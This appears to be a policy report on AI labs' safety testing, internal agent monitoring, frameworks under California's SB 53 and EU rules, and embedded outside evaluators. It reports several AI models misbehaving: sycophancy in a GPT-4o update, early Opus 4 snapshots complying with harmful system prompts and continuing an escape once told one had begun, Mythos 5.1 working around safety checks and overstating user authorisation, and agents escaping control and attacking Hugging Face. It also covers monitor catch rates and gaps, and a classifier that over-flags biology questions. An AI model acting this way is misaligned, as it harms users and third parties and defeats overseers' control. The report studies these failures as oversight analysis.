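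Amodei also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait. A company can bear a wait that short alone, but METR's reviews of Opus 4.6 drew on weeks of public use, which a two-week internal wait would not provide.

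## Whether everyday usefulness protects testing and monitoring

Company leaders rarely decide on a pause or delay, but engineers test models and monitor them in use every day. Much of that work should survive without pressure from regulators or critics, because a company that neglects it will sell a worse product. Hermle and Leicht left such work out of their prediction for this reason. Events since 2025 mostly support them on faults that customers notice, but the evidence is weaker for rare and dangerous faults. Even where testing and monitoring continue, companies may never show outsiders the results.

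### How engineers debug with an evaluation

During training, a developer saves copies of the model, called snapshots. Engineers give each snapshot the same test questions. If bad answers become much more common between two snapshots, the likely cause is something that changed in between, such as the training data or the way the developer rewards answers. The engineers correct the suspected cause and run the test again. If the score recovers, they keep the test and run it on later models, which takes little work because the test is already written.

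Anthropic went through most of this cycle before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In the model's system card, Anthropic reported that early snapshots were far too obedient to system prompts, the instructions a business or the developer gives a model before a conversation starts. When asked to by a system prompt, they would plan terrorist attacks or buy stolen identities in a simulated marketplace. In one set of tests, the system prompt described a deceptive app, typically one that gave medical advice to sell sham products, and early snapshots went along with it in almost every case.

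While looking into this, staff found they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset with harmful system prompts. (Fine-tuning is the later training that shapes how a model behaves.) Anthropic did not think the omission was the only cause, so it restored the data and made several other changes to its training methods. The final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

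Anthropic would have wanted to fix this fault even if nobody outside had known about it, since a model that helps swindle its users could easily cause a scandal. But an outside evaluator, Apollo Research, had seen the fault when it tested an early snapshot, and advised against deploying that snapshot, even inside the company. Anthropic agreed that the behaviour was "highly concerning" and blamed most of it on the same obedience to system prompts. It had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model, so it relied on its own tests of similar scenarios to conclude that the problem had gone. That may well satisfy an engineer who has found the cause and watched the scores recover, but a sceptical outsider would want Apollo to repeat its tests.

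### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Engineers can only debug a fault that somebody has thought to measure. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how this happened.

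OpenAI combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update then went through four kinds of review. Automated tests measured personality and skills such as maths and coding. Expert staff spent time talking to the model. Safety tests, which could block a release, mostly covered harm by malicious users. A small number of real users also tried the update. The automated test results were generally good and the trial users seemed to like the model, but none of the tests specifically tracked sycophancy. Researchers at OpenAI were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the company had not made that work part of its release process.

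Some of the expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update, a decision it now calls wrong.

The results of OpenAI's user trials were less independent of the model's training than they looked, because the measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the kind of feedback OpenAI had just trained the model to win. A model that had learned to flatter would probably do well in such a trial.

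OpenAI corrected the problem quickly. By Sunday 27 April staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat problems with deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even if it could not measure them precisely and user trials looked good.

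In its answers to a 2026 Future of Life Institute survey, OpenAI said that tests on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm were now part of its standard set for launches. About a year earlier, emotional reliance had still been a research topic. In these tests, a simulated user responds to the model, so testers can see whether a long conversation gradually goes wrong. OpenAI introduced these tests partly because models had begun to get nearly everything right on the older ones.

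Engineering value may not be the whole explanation. By then, a growing number of lawsuits accused OpenAI, Google and others of running chatbots that had encouraged users to harm themselves. A company facing such claims has a strong legal reason to test for the problem, even if its engineers don't find the test useful.

OpenAI's promise to block releases is harder to check because the company did not say how bad a result would have to be to block one. For example, it released GPT-6.2 Astra even though the model was less open than its predecessor about obstacles in its work. This may have been reasonable, since a model can get worse in one respect and better in many others. But outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI seriously considered holding the model back.

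### Regressions in Anthropic's 2026 models

In June 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 had become worse in some ways at responding to users who talked about suicide and self-harm. The company largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt in its own Claude app, much as OpenAI had done on that Sunday night, and said it was working on a fix in training for later models. A new system prompt is quick to write, but it only protects people who use Anthropic's app, because businesses that build products on Claude write their own system prompts.

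Anthropic kept the test, and its September card for Fable 5.1 again has a section on suicide and self-harm. It also disclosed a different regression in that card, where the new model gave undesirable answers to harmful single-message requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. The safety instructions in the app's system prompt helped here too. A quick fix that protects most users could make a lasting one seem less urgent, but three months is too short to tell whether this has happened.

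### Monitoring customers for misuse

A company has its own reasons to catch criminals who use its models, including its reputation and the risk of lawsuits. But the victims of a fraud or a cyberattack are often not its customers, so poor monitoring hurts it less than a coding assistant that doesn't work. Honest customers also bear much of the burden of monitoring.

The burden comes mainly from false alarms, which are hard to avoid when misuse is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10 million biology conversations involve people who want to make a weapon. A classifier that catches 95 of them and wrongly flags one innocent conversation in 1,000 would raise about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* includes a reviewer's complaint that Anthropic's system switched users to a weaker model over a sometimes comically wide range of biology questions.

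Users of Fable 5 also had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. This lets staff examine the data if they suspect misuse, but a business that handles confidential records may be unable to accept it. Anthropic could probably insist on this condition because Fable 5 was, in the same reviewer's opinion, obviously the best model available. A company with an equally good rival would lose more customers by doing so.

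Honest customers complain when a classifier blocks them, but nobody complains about misuse the company never noticed. Developers will therefore feel more pressure to reduce false alarms than to catch more abuse. By September, Anthropic had changed its safeguards so that Fable 5.1 produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch. But it still accepted more false alarms than it did for Opus 5, a less capable model, because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking.

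Anthropic's offline monitoring, which has already lost priority, is a backstop to the real-time classifiers. It will seldom find anything if they work, so staff may see little value in it until the classifiers fail.

OpenAI regularly publishes reports on malicious uses it has disrupted, and the Future of Life Institute lists these reports among the company's achievements. They can help other companies recognise the same schemes, and they are good publicity, so OpenAI has reason to continue them. But the reports can only cover the abuse OpenAI found, so readers cannot tell from them how much it missed.

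### Monitoring a company's own AI agents

Developers now let AI agents write and run a lot of code on company systems. A badly behaved agent can directly damage the company's work, so monitoring these agents has clearer engineering value than monitoring customers.

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 describes how the company monitors its coding agents. For more than 90% of employees, a Claude model checks a portion of what the agents do and flags about 10,000 cases a week. A second model removes common false alarms, software summarises the rest, and a researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts each week. In the largest of four early tests, the first model caught 91% of 187 artificial examples of subtle attacks. Anthropic had not tested the second model in the same way, so the share of attacks that would reach a human was unknown.

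The company had found no action that would significantly raise the risk of a catastrophe. Judged by that risk, almost all of the 10,000 weekly flags were false alarms or minor. Anthropic later dropped its routine check of training data because it found nothing new, but monitoring of agents has a better chance of lasting because it also catches smaller faults that engineers want to fix.

Anthropic reported that by September monitoring had caught Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, working around safety checks, sometimes overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. The model was trying to finish the user's task and did not seem to have a goal of its own.

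Ordinary testing would struggle to find something so rare. Anthropic collected 414 transcripts in its main automated audit of the final version of Opus 4. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would have about a 4% chance of appearing in a random sample of that size. Testers improve the odds by designing scenarios that provoke bad behaviour, but they have to guess which scenarios to try. Monitoring covers situations that nobody thought of, but only once the model is in use.

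OpenAI also uses one AI model to monitor others. It told the Future of Life Institute that the monitor reads everything its standard internal coding agents do, including their written reasoning, and alerts the company to actions that may go against a user's intentions or company rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists other possible safeguards. Agents could be made to wait for a person's approval, which would slow down work, or staff could review logs afterwards, which avoids the delay but may reveal damage too late.

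OpenAI answered the survey before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. After the break-in, it admitted that its monitoring was incomplete. The company seems to have monitored the agents that staff worked with every day and left gaps in places that fewer people saw. It then extended the monitoring, even though this took a lot of computing power. Usefulness had evidently not been a strong enough reason to do so earlier. Outside testers have also found gaps in internal monitoring, which were then partly fixed.

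The institute looked for public plans to monitor models that companies use internally. The table shows what it had found by June 2026.

| Company | What it has said about monitoring internal use |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | An AI monitor covers all standard internal coding agents |
| Anthropic | It promises to log all critical AI development work and have AI analyse the logs |
| Google DeepMind | It will add safeguards, such as monitoring a model's reasoning, if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable |
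| Meta | It will regularly assess catastrophic risk from internal use, relying partly on monitoring |
| Z.ai | No public plan, but it told the institute that it logs and analyses all internal use |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | No public plan found |

### Rare and severe faults

Staff with too many faults to investigate will start with the ones that cause the most trouble. In its February report, Anthropic said it was more likely to assign a large team to a major problem such as reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without properly doing the task, and less likely to investigate rarer failures with no clear path to catastrophe. This is a sensible use of limited time, but the first sign of a serious problem may be a rare, odd event whose importance nobody yet understands. Anthropic expected its investigations to catch blatant misalignment, but it had not evaluated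 how good they were and thought they might miss subtler forms.

The Opus 4 card describes a fault that got less attention. If testers told the model that it had already escaped from Anthropic's servers, it would generally continue the escape. Anthropic found that ordinary training did little to discourage this and added a specific remedy only very late, so the behaviour was still largely present in the released model. The company was not very worried, because models seldom tried to escape unprompted and it believed its security could stop them. That judgement was probably right for Opus 4, but staff did much more about the model's obedience to harmful system prompts, which any business customer could have run into.

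The changes from Opus 5 to Mythos 5.1 also fit this pattern. Anthropic found the new model less likely to ignore explicit instructions, invent inputs or falsely say it had finished a task, all of which annoy paying customers, but somewhat more willing to cooperate with misuse. One comparison is weak evidence, and Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 on the audit as a whole. But we would expect more results like this if customers' complaints guided the work.

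Some of the riskiest uses get no monitoring from the developer, though there can be good reasons for this. The Claude Gov models, made for national security work, refuse fewer requests. Their users need a security clearance and work on classified networks, and in February 2026 Anthropic reported that it did not monitor what those users did. The customer may have its own controls, and a government is unlikely to want a company reading its classified work. In the same report, Anthropic said that some employees had opted out of internal monitoring, for instance because they handled user data that the system could not yet protect well enough.

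Engineers' needs can also work against safety, because engineers want to start using a powerful new model as soon as possible, which leaves less time to test it first. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside evaluators finished their safety tests of a new model after many teams in the company had started using it. The institute recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before many teams start using a model.

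Anthropic's policy has a similar division between what the company promises to do and what it only recommends for the whole industry. It promises to analyse its logs for suspicious behaviour by people as well as by models. Stricter controls, such as enforcing its usage rules against employees "up to and including the CEO", are only recommendations. Supervising the chief executive does little for engineers and would most benefit outsiders worried about someone misusing a very powerful model.

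### When testing continues but publication does not

Z.ai, a Chinese company, illustrates the difference between a practice and the evidence for it. If its survey answers are accurate, it monitors its internal models more thoroughly than some competitors that have published plans. Someone who read only its public documents would conclude that it did no such monitoring. The institute has no easy way to check the answers, so their usefulness depends on how much readers trust the company.

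OpenAI put the GPT-4o update through a long review but did not announce it in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It later admitted that its release notes had said too little. OpenAI's first explanation of the failure, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mostly described planned improvements. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin", but he was delighted with the longer account that followed days later and compared it to a good report on a service outage.

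OpenAI had little choice but to explain a fault that so many people had seen. If the expert testers had persuaded the company to hold the update back, the lesson would have been just as useful to its engineers, but outsiders might never have heard about it. OpenAI promised to describe the known limitations of future updates, including small ones. Its card for the small update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna suggests it has at least partly kept this promise.

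Anthropic disclosed that early snapshots of Opus 4 were willing to plan terrorist attacks, a fault it had largely fixed before release. Customers would not have discovered this, and the disclosure was bound to produce unpleasant headlines. Engineering needs cannot explain why the company published it, because the repair was finished. Its reasons must have been closer to those behind the rest of its long system cards, such as prestige or a wish to have the problem on record.

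### When a test stops being good evidence

Repeated use can make a test worthless as evidence even if engineers still find it useful. Suppose a model gives bad answers to 100 test questions, and the developer trains it on better answers to those questions. A perfect score afterwards shows only that the model has learned those answers. To find out whether the training fixed the underlying fault, the developer needs to test the model on similar questions that were kept out of training.

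Anthropic lost some tests in roughly this way. While examining an early snapshot of Opus 4, staff noticed that it sometimes referred to a fictional chicken company from one of Anthropic's experiments on deceptive AI. Anthropic concluded that the model's training data had included about 150,000 public transcripts from the research, without the instructions explaining that the setting was fictional. It largely removed the behaviour by training the model to respond to the experiment's prompts as an earlier, unaffected Claude model would. But Anthropic could no longer rely on tests from that research, because the model had in effect seen them before.

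The repair was successful from an engineer's point of view, but it deprived outsiders of a source of evidence about whether Opus 4 would deceive its developer. Anthropic admitted this openly and began marking its published transcripts so that developers could filter them out of future training data.

The same danger applies to monitoring. A model's written reasoning is useful to monitors only if it reflects how the model reached its decision. If a developer rewards reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to produce it without behaving any better. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some released models in a limited number of cases. It said it had fixed the problem and found no clear evidence that the models had become harder to monitor.

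In the same survey, OpenAI agreed that developers should be cautious about training that could encourage models to hide their reasoning. It did not select a separate statement that companies should disclose how they train that reasoning, although it had published an account of its own mistake in May. Its engineers have good reason to protect a monitor they rely on. Outsiders also need to know about such mistakes, because otherwise they can't tell how far to trust a reassuring result from the monitor.

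## Whether legal duties preserve substance

Companies continue much of their testing because their engineers need it, but that gives them little reason to publish the results. California, New York and the European Union have tried to fill part of that gap by legally requiring safety frameworks and reports. The rules make it risky for a developer to publish nothing or to ignore its own framework. They do much less to keep the framework demanding, and at least one developer has relaxed a voluntary commitment down to the legal minimum.

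### What the rules require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its heaviest duties on large frontier developers. These are companies that have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, such as danger thresholds, outside assessment and the risks of models that only employees use. It must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new text and a justification.

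A developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer's report must summarise its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

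Some information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Large developers also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The law exempts both the reports and the summaries from public records requests.

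New York's RAISE Act closely resembles California's law, but developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states by AEI, a Washington think tank.

The European rules go further. The AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and the safety chapter of its Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show by other means that it meets the Act. Signatories give the European AI Office their framework and a report on each model, and in most cases they must use independent evaluators. Zhu notes that they must also assess their framework at least every twelve months and send the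 office any update within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why it changed. They need to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk, so officials may see much that the public does not.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union, AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers, with most duties on those with revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
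| What the public sees | Framework, justifications for changes, transparency reports | Framework and safety information | Summaries where necessary |
| What officials see | Incident reports, summaries of internal risk | Incident reports | Framework, model reports, serious incidents |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
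| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European penalty is $600 million. California would have to prove 600 separate violations, each serious enough for the state's maximum penalty, to reach the same sum.

### Having a document, following it and making it demanding

SB 53 requires a large developer to have a framework and comply with it, but doesn't require the framework to be demanding. For example, the developer has to describe how it "approaches" outside assessment, and could probably satisfy this by saying that it uses outside evaluators when it thinks they would help. California Assembly staff recognised this in their analysis of an earlier draft, writing that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans". That draft would have required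 yearly third-party audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill.

Without auditors, a company's breach of its duty to follow a framework will usually come to light through its own documents or employees. SB 53 protects staff who report a serious danger or a violation, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer in another department who noticed a skipped test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also give the protected staff an anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates on any investigation, and tell their officers and directors about the reports every quarter.

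The law also gives developers a reason to word their commitments vaguely. Suppose one developer promises ten specific tests before each release and runs nine, while another promises "appropriate testing" and runs three. The first has broken its framework and risks a penalty, although it ran three times as many tests.

Two provisions reduce this problem. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements, in any document, about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. So the second developer would take some legal risk by boasting of thorough testing. A developer that redacts a published document must also explain the redaction as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years, so that a later investigator has it to examine.

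The European code's requirements are more substantive. Signatories must set measurable risk levels, decide in advance which are acceptable, and leave a safety margin. The developer still proposes the levels, but the AI Office can question them and is backed by much larger penalties.

### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. The framework sorts dangers into tiers within four categories of "systemic risk", including harmful manipulation, and sabotage and loss of control. These terms come from the European code, so Anthropic seems to have written it for more than California. The framework also promises a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update. This closely follows the California law, but the changelog is Anthropic's addition.

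The compliance framework is less detailed than the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, as a security provision carried over from one to the other shows. Version 2.2 of the voluntary policy called for plans to audit the company's security. Anthropic expected these to include independent validation of its threat modelling, checks on whether a sample of security controls worked, and periodic tests by experts who had proved themselves in competitions. The compliance framework says that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed to ensure effectiveness". Anthropic may well still do everything in the older text, but it could now do much less without violating either document.

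Gallagher calls the result a "dual-track system", in which Anthropic keeps its detailed promises voluntary and makes only vague ones legally binding. She also points out that when Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it suggested the law would make companies spell out how they evaluate and reduce risks. Her organisation, The Midas Project, expects other developers to follow if even the most safety-conscious company responds to a binding law by promising less.

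There is still a reasonable case for two documents. The voluntary policy contains ambitious goals, recommendations that Anthropic says it cannot carry out alone, and experiments that may fail. If each of these became a legal duty, the company's lawyers would probably remove most of them. Regulators also need a fairly stable text whose breach they can prove. A modest legal minimum with more ambitious voluntary aims could therefore produce more safety work than a single cautious document. This works only if the voluntary policy stays clearly stronger than the legal minimum. To some extent it has, since Anthropic still publishes Risk Reports that California does not require. But less than eight weeks after the California law took effect, the company dropped its promise to pause, and the law contained no equivalent. Karnofsky had been pushing for that change for a year, so the law is unlikely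 to have caused it.

Anthropic has also changed its legally binding standard when it changed its voluntary policy. It revised the risk tiers in all four categories on 2 March 2026, six days after rewriting the policy. In June and July it changed the threshold for automated research again, and the changelog lists an update of the policy as the reason for the July change. If the company can lower its voluntary standard and then adjust the binding one to match, the binding one offers little protection against weakening. These changes may have been improvements, but outsiders can hardly tell.

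When Zhu collected the documents, Anthropic had withdrawn all three earlier versions of the compliance framework from the site that hosts it, leaving only the July version and its changelog. In the changelog, Anthropic explains the March revision in two sentences, writing in the first that the new tiers "better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". Readers can't tell from this whether a model now reaches a tier sooner or later than before. SB 53 requires developers to publish the new text and a justification, but it doesn't require them to keep the old text online. Anthropic has kept old versions of its voluntary policy public and marked up many of the changes, so changes to the voluntary policy are easier to check than changes to the legally binding framework.

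### Frameworks before and after January 2026

If the duty to justify changes had made revisions easier to follow, companies should have left fewer changes unidentified after 1 January 2026. Zhu compared the silent revision rate before and after that date, using the strict reading, which counts vague mentions as silence. The rate was 60% for the three earlier revisions with a published account (92 of 153 material changes) and 67% for the five later ones (160 of 239).

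The difference does not show that the law made things worse, because the two groups are very small (three revisions and five) and come mostly from different companies. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both groups, and Anthropic's rate rose while Google DeepMind's fell. The later group also includes Naver, which California's law may not cover.

The date does not cleanly separate the periods before and after legal duties either. California's governor signed the law in September 2025, so companies had three months to prepare, and the European duties had begun in August. The comparison also uses Anthropic's voluntary policy, but the company relies on the other document to comply with SB 53, so the law cannot be expected to have much effect on the policy.

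There was also little reason to expect the rate to fall, because a company can justify changing its framework without listing what it changed. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and whether it strengthens or weakens the framework. This would take little extra work, since a developer has to compare the two texts anyway. It would make weakening much easier to see, but a developer could still weaken its framework and comply fully by listing the changes accurately.

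The figures omit what may be the most serious case. xAI published no account of its revision of 30 June 2026, in which Zhu counted 44 material changes, including 24 that weakened the document. SB 53 appears to require xAI to justify changes on this scale, unless it uses another document to comply.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The first public allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks, when The Midas Project accused OpenAI in February of breaking its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Fortune (2026) that the potential violation was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

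In September, the same group made a second allegation, that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had published a long system card for GPT-6 Astra with many results on alignment and monitoring, so the dispute seems to be about whether test results count as the risk assessment that OpenAI promised. California is not known to have imposed a penalty over either allegation.

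The July attack on Hugging Face was a harder test of SB 53 and exposed a large gap in it. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Three of the law's four categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Hundreds of AI agents could therefore attack another company for more than two days without the developer having to report it under SB 53.

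Even if the attack had qualified, the public might have learned little from the report, because the state would have kept it confidential. From 2027 the emergency office will publish only anonymised, aggregate information once a year. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed far more, though staying silent would have been difficult once Hugging Face knew about the attack. The reporting deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. A developer that monitors its models poorly will discover fewer incidents and so have fewer to report.

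In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as the first such request from a major AI lab and notes that OpenAI once opposed the law. A duty on every lab would burden OpenAI less than acting alone, particularly as it was already improving its monitoring. But its proposed definition of a serious incident was narrow. It covered conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information, which closely matches the Hugging Face attack. It would not cover agents that broke into OpenAI's own systems, although the company separately asked for stronger protections against models that circumvent internal security.

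California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November without waiting for an amendment. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two much older laws but not SB 53. The first, the state's Unfair Competition Law, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second allows public authorities to have a public nuisance stopped. SB 53 could still play a part in the case because courts can treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

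The older laws suit Bonta's aims better. SB 53 provides only for civil penalties against developers, but he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the practices he is challenging (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The older laws also let him sue over conduct that falls outside SB 53's definition of an incident.

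The complaint is largely about decoupling. It accuses OpenAI of telling the public that it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight, while failing to follow its internal policies and missing signs that agents had escaped. It also says OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is accurate, an investigation with subpoenas revealed a figure that the reporting rules had not. But the office also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling by answering the subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the office.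 No court has yet ruled on these claims.

The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that a coalition of 15 states was demanding transparency and accountability after the breach. In California, Bonta's office has been building its own AI expertise while investigating xAI, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*.

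In Europe, the AI Office has had full enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to reduce a risk. The Commission can also impose fines, restrict a model, or remove it from the European market. Supporters of outside inspection consider these powers essential. Four months is too short to judge whether they have changed how developers behave.

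The US federal government has been trying to override state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. In March 2026, Gallagher reports, the White House asked Congress to override the states' AI rules but proposed no federal replacements covering frameworks, outside checks or minimum standards. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. The general laws in Bonta's suit might survive a federal statute aimed only at AI rules, depending on how Congress wrote it. Even the threat of an override could weaken SB 53, since a company has less reason to build expensive compliance systems for duties that may soon disappear.

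### What the law has preserved

The law has probably helped keep companies publishing, and publishing on time. Anthropic and xAI both issued frameworks in the last two weeks of 2025, just before the California duty began. Google took 22 days to publish a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, and a similar delay for a new frontier model would now risk a penalty. The effect is probably greatest on companies that used to publish late. Anthropic and OpenAI already published most of their system cards on time, so little of that is due to the law.

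The law leaves developers some discretion even over timing. Google updated Deep Think six weeks after SB 53 took effect and published no new card for a week. The law requires a report for a "substantially modified" model, but it lets a developer describe in its framework how it decides when a model has changed that much. A report of a few pages could also meet the law's content requirements, so they do not explain why some companies publish hundreds of pages, and they would not stop those companies from cutting most of that detail.

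The record on hollowing out is worse, although some of the evidence is encouraging. By Zhu's count, companies added 121 commitments in the six revisions since January 2026, compared with 52 in the previous six. Meta's single revision accounts for 57 of the 121, but the legal requirements may have helped prompt those additions. Of the changes to existing commitments, 72% weakened them, down slightly from 78%. So the law does not seem to have led companies to back away from their commitments in general.

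In at least one case, however, a company used the law to explain a weaker promise. Microsoft halved how often it must discuss improvements to its framework, and wrote in its changelog that it had adjusted its "update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". California and the European code both set a yearly minimum, and neither prevented Microsoft from continuing to do more. The change is small, but it shows how a legal minimum can lead a company to weaken a practice that exceeded it.

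xAI's revision may be a more serious example. When the company dropped its numerical limit on dishonesty, it promised to apply "systemic risk acceptance criteria" with a "margin of security". This is very close to the language of the European code. The code expects such criteria to be measurable, so the AI Office could object if xAI has nothing more precise in its full documents.

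## Whether evaluators inside the company can replace published evidence

Much of what developers report under the new laws goes only to officials. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also began giving private evaluators confidential access by letting them work inside the company. These evaluators can see records and question staff, which readers of a system card can't do, but they can publish only part of what they learn. When METR reported in November on the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, it had to leave out most of the evidence it had found most informative.

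### Two pledges and an accord

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 12 September by pledging to do the same.

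On 29 September, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (President Trump's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to check it too. An independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

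The accord created no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. He also said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists self-policing as one of the accord's terms, along with pressing ahead and projecting optimism. Mascellino's summary mentions no rules on how much an evaluator should see or may publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have since settled those questions differently.

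*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a GovAI paper by Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), argues that evaluators who test models only from outside a company miss risks that depend on how the company uses and controls those models internally. With access to internal systems, evaluators can attack the safeguards directly and look for weaknesses where two systems meet. They can also ask staff about things nobody wrote down, and read incident logs, agent transcripts and internal policies that the company shares. Charnock and colleagues think most assessments will need access to systems, staff and documents.

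### What the evaluators may see and publish

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started to give METR internal access. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. However, it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but both have less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

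On 16 November, OpenAI described its agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Three will assess how well OpenAI's models are aligned and monitored. The fourth, Goodfire, studies the inner workings of AI models and will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

| Evaluator and company | Access | Publication | Planned length |
|---|---|---|---|
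| METR at Anthropic | Tools and systems close to those of the company's risk team | METR's own assessments, with redactions if Anthropic requires them | Ongoing |
| METR at OpenAI | Model snapshots, transcripts and monitoring records from the largest reinforcement learning run | METR's own report, subject to redaction and delay | First of two intended assessments |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and researchers | Two reports, subject to redaction and delay | Four months |
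| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents | One report on released models only, subject to redaction and delay | Six weeks |

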